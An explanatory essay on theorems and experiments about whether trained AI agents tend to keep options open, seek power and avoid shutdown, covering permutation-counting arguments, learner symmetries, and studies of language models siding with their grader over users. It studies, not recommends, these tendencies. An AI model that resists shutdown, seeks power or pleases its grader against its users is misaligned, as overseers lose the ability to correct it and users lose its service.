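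Shaping doesn't have to affect optimal policies. Give each state s a score Φ(s), with a score of zero once the run ends, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted bonuses over a run add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, because the scores of all other states cancel. If we permute only the main rewards and keep these bonuses fixed, the bonuses don't change the counts for optimal policies. They may greatly change the counts for learned policies, though, because they still steer exploration towards one target.

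### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by permuting its values, since the agent acts on the values it actually has. In the eight-state environment with two rooms, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Most permutations of its values may favour staying on, but this matters only if the agent could easily have had one of those sets of values instead.

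Thorstad doubts that it could. For example, someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her might value these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to arrange the four values, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Yet it isn't just luck that most people help. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of permutations that favour crime but would hardly make anyone more likely to commit one.

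Turner had drawn the opposite conclusion about designing AI. In the November 2021 post he argued that the more ways designers could have got something wrong, the more likely it is, before we know anything else, that they did. The two disagree about c, the likelihood of a permuted version relative to the original. Thorstad thinks c is small for an intelligent agent with some capacity to learn values and reasonably good training. The theorems establish n, but neither they nor Thorstad give an estimate of c, and the example relies on what we already know about people's values. To estimate c for an AI, we would need separate evidence about the values that a given training process produces.

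In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random. The value of each possible outcome to the agent has the same expectation, is as likely to be above that expectation by a given amount as below it, and is independent of the values of other outcomes. Gallow proves that for any two available acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This agrees with the Pac-Man table, where death beats the cherry in three of the six permutations and loses to it in the other three. B has an advantage only because going right allows a further choice.

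Gallow finds the same advantage in decisions with several steps. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, so an agent with random desires will probably wait.

But the option that leaves more choices later can also be the more dangerous one. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can stop and stay alive, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game allows up to nine rounds, nine of the ten plans begin by pulling the trigger, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan has a 90% chance of playing. The set-copy theorems don't apply to this game, because relabelling can't turn certain survival into a gamble.

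If the random desires also follow a normal distribution, Gallow shows that the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Certain death had a similar advantage in the version of Pac-Man where each door led to a gamble between the fruits.

Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. A system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want. Gallow calls this a fair concern and concludes that we need empirical work on which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

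### Results that do not depend on weights

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes weaker assumptions than Gallow does. It treats all permutations of a utility function as equally likely but doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. It also assumes that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The paper presents these assumptions as a model of ignorance about an agent's goals. Given that ignorance, a two-to-one count becomes a probability of at least two thirds, leaving ties aside. But someone who knows what the designer was trying to achieve has no reason to treat the permutations as equally likely.

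A larger set that merely contains a relabelled copy of a smaller one may have no advantage even under these assumptions. In the paper's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The third outcome always has the same probability, so the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. These two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make the agent more likely to go down.

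Some of the paper's other results hold however we weight the goals. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes with a probability of one third each, and can gain the ability to move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. It can then raise its expected utility by a tenth of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes, so it will want this ability unless it values all three equally.

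The agent would even take some risk to get it. If failure means ending up with its least favourite of the three outcomes, the agent will accept any chance of failure below 13%, or up to 23% if it values the middle outcome as little as the worst.

Real choices like this are hard to find. The larger set has to include everything in the smaller set and improve on it in every direction, while most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. The paper suggests that money, energy and computing power come close, since they help with many goals, but describes this as a considerable idealisation.

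Survival can meet a weaker version of this condition, in which the larger set only has to include the smaller one. If Pac-Man could go right and still reach the same "death" ending later, no reward function on the endings could make going left, where he dies immediately, strictly better, and there would be no need to count permutations. But in the version that Turner and colleagues analysed, dying later leads to a different final screen. A designer can therefore still make going left strictly better by rewarding the exact screen that follows immediate death, but not by using a reward that depends only on whether Pac-Man is alive at the end.

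## Deep networks and language models as learners

Designers choose the reward functions a learner trains on, but the learner also has its own biases. The exact results for Q-learning are for a learner that stores its estimates in a table. A neural network calculates every estimate from one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, so a reward in one state can change the estimate for another. The four-to-one result for the five-armed bandit holds for any symmetric learner, including some neural networks.

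### Networks that treat every state alike

Suppose a network estimates the value of each state from a one-hot input, which is a list with one number per state, 1 for the current state and 0 for all the others. Each state has its own column of weights in the first layer, and the input selects the column for the current state.

Suppose also that the programmer draws all the first-layer weights independently from the same distribution. Exchanging the columns of two states then gives starting weights that are as likely as the originals. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and this calculation doesn't depend on a column's position. So if we exchange the names and columns of two states throughout a training run, every step stays the same apart from the names. Swapping the two states' rewards therefore swaps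 the probabilities of what the network learns about them.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give this argument for fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next. They call a training algorithm equivariant under a change of inputs if applying it to both the training data and the test input leaves the distribution of predictions the same. The idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng. Only the first layer's starting weights have to meet the condition.

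The property belongs to the training, not to the finished network. As Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, point out, a fully connected network usually gives a different answer when someone rotates its input, even if its training is equivariant under rotations. The two papers cover these cases:

| Network | Starting weights | Training method | Changes of input that make no difference |
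|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Independent, Gaussian | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Rotations, reflections and permutations |
| Fully connected | Independent, identically distributed | Adam or AdaGrad | Permutations |
| Convolutional, with edges that wrap round | Random | Gradient descent | Shifts of the image |
| Transformer without position information | Independent, identically distributed | Gradient descent | Reordering the tokens |

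For one-hot inputs, permutations are all we need, so the first two rows both qualify.

These results cover learning from examples that the network did not collect, but in reinforcement learning the network's choices determine the next state. The argument still works one step at a time if the relabelling preserves the transitions and the random moves treat all actions alike, as in the tabular case. If the network has one output per action, the starting weights of those outputs must also be independent and identically distributed. A deep Q-learner that meets these conditions in the five-armed bandit has a four-to-one tendency towards the larger set, however little it has trained. In the five-room house, no network can restore the symmetry, because the closet is still nearer than the garden.

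Unequal starting values broke the symmetry of the tabular learner. A network with random weights also starts with unequal values in any one run, but every arm is equally likely to start highest, so the symmetry holds on average over many runs. If a programmer fixes the random seed, every run starts from the same unequal values, and the count over the five arrangements may not be four to one.

### Images, convolution and pretraining

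A network that plays Atari games receives images, so swapping the names of two states means swapping two images. In general, no rearrangement of the pixels swaps those two images and leaves all the others unchanged.

For networks in the first row of the table, we know exactly which relabellings of the states are still harmless. Li and colleagues show that such a network's prediction for a new input depends on that input only through its inner products with the training inputs. (The inner product of two lists is the sum of the products of matching entries, so for images it measures how much they overlap.) If a relabelling leaves every inner product between the states' inputs unchanged, some rotation or reflection turns each input into its relabelled counterpart, and training treats the two versions alike. One-hot inputs meet this condition under every relabelling, because the inner product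 of any two different states is 0, but screens from a game rarely meet it.

Overlap alone can reverse a tendency. An example is a version of the three-outcome Pac-Man in which the screens for the cherry and the apple have an inner product of 1/2, the screen for death has an inner product of 0 with both, and each screen has an inner product of 1 with itself. The learner is the simplest possible network, a weighted sum of the inputs with all weights starting at zero and a step size of 1. It always picks the outcome with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. One outcome has a reward of −1 and the others have 0.

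Suppose the cherry has the penalty. With one-hot inputs, trying the cherry lowers its estimate to −1 and leaves the apple and death at 0, so the learner picks those two equally often. With overlapping inputs, the same experience also lowers the apple's estimate to −0.5. Death is then the only outcome at 0, so the learner picks it every time. The table shows the chance that the learner has learned to die after ten tries.

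| Penalty on | One-hot inputs | Overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Cherry | 49.7% | 98.8% |
| Apple | 49.7% | 98.8% |

With one-hot inputs, all three arrangements favour the fruit, two of them narrowly. With overlapping inputs, two of the three favour death, although the rewards, transitions and exploration method are the same. If one outcome has a reward of 1 instead of a penalty, both learners favour the fruit by two to one.

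Convolution builds in a more specific assumption. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a key wherever the key appears. Its training is symmetric under shifts. If every reward on a map that wraps round moves three columns to the right, what the network learns moves with them. The symmetry doesn't cover moving one reward while the rest stay in place.

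This assumption makes learning from images much faster. Li and colleagues trained networks to judge which of two colour channels in an image had the larger norm, a measure of overall intensity. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones on random noise and on photographs. On a related theoretical task, the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows with the square of the input's size, while a convolutional network needs only a constant number.

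Pretraining removes most of the remaining symmetry. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so its weights are no longer independent random draws. The words "death" and "cherry" already have very different connections to the rest of the model, and swapping their rewards doesn't swap those connections.

Some natural swaps are still symmetries of training when a network starts with random weights. One is Turner's swap of x for y in the running robot's reward. If a fully connected network receives x and y as two of its inputs, exchanging them permutes the inputs. As long as the robot's body, its sensors and the floor are also symmetric between x and y, training on the swapped reward is exactly as likely to produce a robot that runs along y as training on the original reward is to produce one that runs along x. The network has no such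 symmetry for the vast number of scrambled reward maps that nobody would write.

### What symmetry costs

Abbe and Boix-Adserà build on an observation in Ng's paper: if an equivariant algorithm can learn some function, it can learn every relabelled version of that function equally well. This is close to being retargetable, and it has a price. They prove that if the relabelled versions are so diverse that no single function correlates with most of them, an equivariant form of gradient descent can't learn any of them efficiently. (The proof assumes that the relabelling leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged.)

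In a small example from Li and colleagues, each input has one non-zero entry, either 1 or −1, and the task is to report its sign. A person would spot this rule after a few examples. The entry can be in any of d positions, and the learner gets d/2 training examples. If the entry is in a position that didn't appear in training, the input's inner product with every training example is zero, whichever sign the entry has. A learner with rotational symmetry is then equally likely to answer "plus" for either sign, so it is right half the time on these inputs. Training covers at most half of the positions, so the learner gets at least a quarter of all cases wrong.

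On a 10 × 10 grid where each cell's reward is its column number, a network with one-hot inputs that has visited 50 cells has no information about how rewards differ among the other 50. A network that receives the column number as an input could infer every cell's reward from a few cells. But this advantage disappears if the designer scrambles the rewards, because it depends on their following a simple pattern.

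Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, which is plausible when an algorithm improves by exploring more thoroughly. An algorithm that improves by exploiting regularities in natural rewards gets better at following those rewards, but may get worse at following arbitrary permutations of them.

### Goals that are compatible with training

A trained network also has to act in situations its training never covered, where its behaviour depends on how it generalises. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the permutation argument to such situations. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training, represented as a reward function, and that this may differ from the reward function it trained on. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in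 training are optimal.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down for certain and the others keep it running. The shutdown state gives its reward once. A recurrent state is one the agent can keep returning to, collecting its reward each time.

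The proof compares the two kinds of state:

1. Count the recurrent states whose expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, is above one. Call this number n.
2. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than each of these n states, since otherwise the agent would do better to go there instead.
3. Swap the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the n states. The agent can now collect the higher reward more than once, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
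4. Each of the n swaps puts the higher reward on a different state, so no two of them produce the same goal.

This meets the conditions for n-retargetability. Leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

The discount factor determines how many states count. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is

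γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is above one for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 for states up to 459 steps away.

The guarantee can be exact or far too low. Suppose the agent can reach three states in one step and stay in any of them, and γ is 0.9. If one of the four states (these three and shutdown) has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the agent avoids shutdown in three of the four arrangements. If the rewards are 10, 5, 1 and 0, it avoids shutdown in all 24, because even when shutdown has the reward of 10, staying in the state with a reward of 5 is worth five times as much.

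This strong result depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. If the agent keeps collecting it, as in Turner and colleagues' setting, shutdown has a discounted visit count of 10 at γ = 0.9. A running agent can match that count only by staying in a state one step away.

### The assumptions behind the result

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. One assumption is that no reward is negative. If every reward were between −2 and −1, the result would reverse. At γ = 0.9, the discounted return would be at least −2 for shutting down and at most −10 for running forever, so shutting down would be optimal under every permutation.

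They also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The proof needs a second assumption, which they don't state, that no action could have taken the agent from its training states to the new state. Suppose that in training the agent stays in a room with a reward of 1 per step, and that an unopened door leads to the new state. Behind the door are a shutdown switch and a vault where the agent can stay. With γ at 0.9, staying in the room is worth 10. If shutdown has a reward of 5 and the vault has 0, opening the door is worth 4.5, so never opening it is optimal and this goal is compatible with training. If we swap the two rewards, opening the door is worth 45. An agent with that goal would have opened the door during training, so the swapped goal isn't compatible and isn't counted. The proof works if the second assumption is added.

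The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Taken literally, this is impossible, because doubling all the rewards in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, and there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded set. But the argument still holds if goals that differ only by a permutation of the rewards in unvisited states are equally likely, as they would be if rewards were uniform between 0 and 1.

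CoinRun fits badly with the assumption that the rewards of unfamiliar screens are a random draw. Under that assumption, the agent would have no particular reason to run to the end of an unfamiliar level, but it did, presumably because the new screens resembled the old ones. The example shows that several goals can fit the same training, but that the learner isn't equally likely to end up with each. We would expect a symmetric learner with one-hot inputs to treat unseen states evenly, but CoinRun agents learn from images.

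### Whether a trained agent has a goal at all

Krakovna and Kramar's argument assumes that the agent has learned a goal. Turner argued in the 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't take this for granted, and certainly can't assume that the goal is the training reward.

Suppose the robot in the five-room house has learned to go right to the garden, and somebody moves the garden's reward to the closet after training ends. The robot still goes right, because its table contains estimates of returns and nothing in it refers to the reward function. A larger network could in principle work the same way. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical model of training, describes the extreme case as a look-up table of good actions for every training environment.

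Turner later wrote that his paper on optimal policies strongly encourages readers to mistake reward for what a trained agent pursues, and that his 2022 paper with Tadepalli does so less. He added disclaimers to the first paper and edited the second. He had also hesitated to publicise the second paper because he feared it would reinforce a misleading picture of AI systems as utility maximisers. He still thought that paper's results were informative about any system that makes decisions based on how many diamonds or paperclips they lead to.

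The training criterion avoids the problem because it refers only to where the learned policy goes, so it applies equally to a policy with a goal and to a look-up table. But it requires us to know how training responds when the rewards change, and we usually don't know that for situations outside training. Krakovna and Kramar deal with this missing knowledge by assuming a goal.

### Counting and the learner's biases

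Belrose and Pope objected to this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticised the argument that trained systems will probably scheme against their designers because more goals lead to scheming than to honesty. They replied that a similar count would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks never generalise.

There are 1,024 lists of ten zeros and ones. Suppose a network learns a yes-or-no rule from the correct answers for half of them. Then 2⁵¹² rules fit the training data perfectly, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ of these agree with the intended rule on even 90% of the other lists. Choosing among them at random would give about 50% accuracy on those lists. Networks often do far better on unseen data, so training evidently doesn't choose at random.

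A count like this does correctly predict the result of Li and colleagues' sign task. Their learner was right half the time on new positions because its training had the matching symmetry. A count of possibilities predicts what a learner will do if the learner treats those possibilities alike, which we have to establish separately. Pretrained models and image networks usually don't treat them alike.

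Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't show that the biases favour the smaller set. A network that generalises from "stay alive in this level" to "stay alive in every level", for example, has a bias towards option-keeping. The Q-learning results follow from how the learner's choices change with the rewards, so they don't rely on choosing evenly among goals.

Another answer does not rely on counting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concedes that the theory makes no prediction in the many situations where no option gives an agent more power than the others. But it argues that predictions become more reliable for agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome, including nearly all those it could have brought about without it, so for most goals it gains something and loses little. It then matters less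 which of those goals training favours, unless training has also made the agent averse to gaining power.

### Starting habits against rewards

In Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" of training, patterns of thinking become more common if they lead to reward, and how common they end up also depends on the learner's implicit priors. Redwood compares this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes a prior belief.

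The three-outcome Pac-Man example shows how the two interact. Suppose a pretrained player begins with a 98% chance of choosing death and a 1% chance of choosing each fruit. Training multiplies the odds of the outcome with reward 10, relative to the outcome with reward 0, by a factor F that grows with training. A reward of 5 is halfway between the two, so the odds of that outcome, also relative to the one with reward 0, grow by the square root of F. The six permutations of the rewards then divide as follows.

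| Factor F | Favour fruit | Favour death |
|---|---|---|
| Below 89 | 0 | 6 |
| 89 to 9,600 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 9,600 | 4 | 2 |

At first, the player's behaviour depends entirely on its starting habit, and the two-to-one count appears only after strong selection. If the player starts with no chance of choosing a fruit, no amount of training changes its behaviour, so it acts like the stubborn rule.

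*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this limit with a small table of action probabilities trained with GRPO, a common training method for language models, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait didn't affect the reward but could be correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait to begin with, its frequency couldn't change. The changes closely followed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which predicts them from the covariance between trait and reward.

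A policy can become more option-keeping even if nobody rewards it for keeping options open, as long as option-keeping already occurs and tends to accompany high reward. Whether it does depends on the reward function. For a Pac-Man player that starts with equal chances of all three outcomes, the covariance between survival and reward is positive when the reward for death is 0, zero when it is 5 and negative when it is 10. At the very start of training, then, selection for and against survival balances out over the six permutations. The two-to-one count emerges because the player moves towards the best outcome, which also raises survival when the reward for death is 5.

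The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar mathematics to full-scale training. It predicts a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it occurs) from how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this type, log-odds rise at a steady rate for a given reward advantage, so a behaviour that starts at one in a million takes about three times as long to reach even odds as one that starts at one in a hundred.

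The Beam team fitted one learning constant on a single run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would improve in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, higher than when the prediction used only the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. The same constant, combined with measurements from before training, also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. This is direct evidence that changing the reward can redirect a language model's behaviour, and it also shows that the size of the change depends on what the model already does.

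Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies the same dependence and calls one of its effects "rich-get-richer". If a model already shows a behaviour often, training has more opportunities to reinforce it. Two equally rewarded behaviours can therefore end up with very different frequencies, which would happen only by chance with a symmetric learner.

### Testing whether training can be redirected

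Experimenters can also test the training criterion directly by using the permuted rewards that Turner suggested. Turner and Tadepalli did not do this with a deep network. Go-Explore's robot-arm experiment comes close, but it had a single reward that moved between four shelves, all of them targets that people would naturally choose. The Beam runs used many reward functions, but not permutations of one another.

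A proper test is practical for small networks. An experimenter has to repeat training with different random seeds to compare how often it reaches A under one reward function with how often it reaches a copy of A under the swapped one. With 100 runs for each reward function, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 7 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 400 runs for each, it is at most 3.5 points. Covering all 24 permutations of the four item weights in Montezuma's Revenge would then take 9,600 training runs, which is feasible for a small imitation of the game but would require a lot of computation for the original.

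An experimenter can also change a language model's goal without retraining it, because a written instruction can serve as the reward function. Suppose a model can either end a session and take prize 1, or continue and choose between prizes 2 and 3, and the prompt assigns the prizes the values 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders. A model that follows its instructions ends the session in the two cases where prize 1 is worth 10 and continues in the other four. A model that continues in all six has a preference for continuing that the assigned goals don't explain. An experimenter can't distinguish these two kinds of model by counting only how often they continue under one goal.

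### Training on many rewards at once

The theorems compare separate learners, each with its own reward function. A modern language model trains on many tasks together, which can turn option-keeping from a tendency across learners into a regular behavior of a single model.

Suppose a single Pac-Man player trains on all six orders of the rewards 10, 5 and 0, mixed at random. If the player can read the rewards before moving, the best policy is still to die when death is worth 10. But if the rewards appear only after the first move, going left to death gives 5 on average. Going right lets the player pick the better of two fruits, which is worth 10 in four of the orders and 5 in the other two, for an average of 8.3. A well-trained player therefore goes right every time, even in the two orders where death is worth more, so in effect it learns to choose the state with more POWER.

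Varied training also favours finding out what the grader rewards and doing that, a different strategy that works under nearly all reward functions. In the version where the player can see the rewards first, always choosing the same outcome earns 5 on average, while choosing based on the rewards earns 10.

Training on more environments favors strategies that carry over between them, even when the total amount of training stays the same. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 attempts of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, that habit gets only ten. A strategy that carries over fully benefits from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

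*Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't, and lets both kinds improve with practice. If reasoning about the grader gives a head start on average, and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do, it comes to dominate once there are enough environments. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. A footnote suggests that much of the analysis could equally describe instrumental power-seeking, if power-seeking helps in enough training environments.

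The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as that practice without thinking about the grader never improves performance when thinking about it. A reader added that thinking about the grader should have a downside. If it only works in combination with local skill, training may improve performance more by building that skill. Another reader noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments but isn't a way of seeking reward. Varied training favours many kinds of general strategies, most of which may be harmless.

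*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it in several training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Option-keeping would benefit in the same way if it helped in most of the environments, but this is a further condition, and the set-copy theorems show how easily an environment's layout can fail to meet it.

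Evidence on whether real training produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. They then measured which one the model sided with, and found that later versions sided more with the grader.

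*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the negative result doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model side with its grader. Both experiments measured whom a model tries to please. A model could score highly on that measure and still readily give up its options whenever the grader rewards it for doing so.
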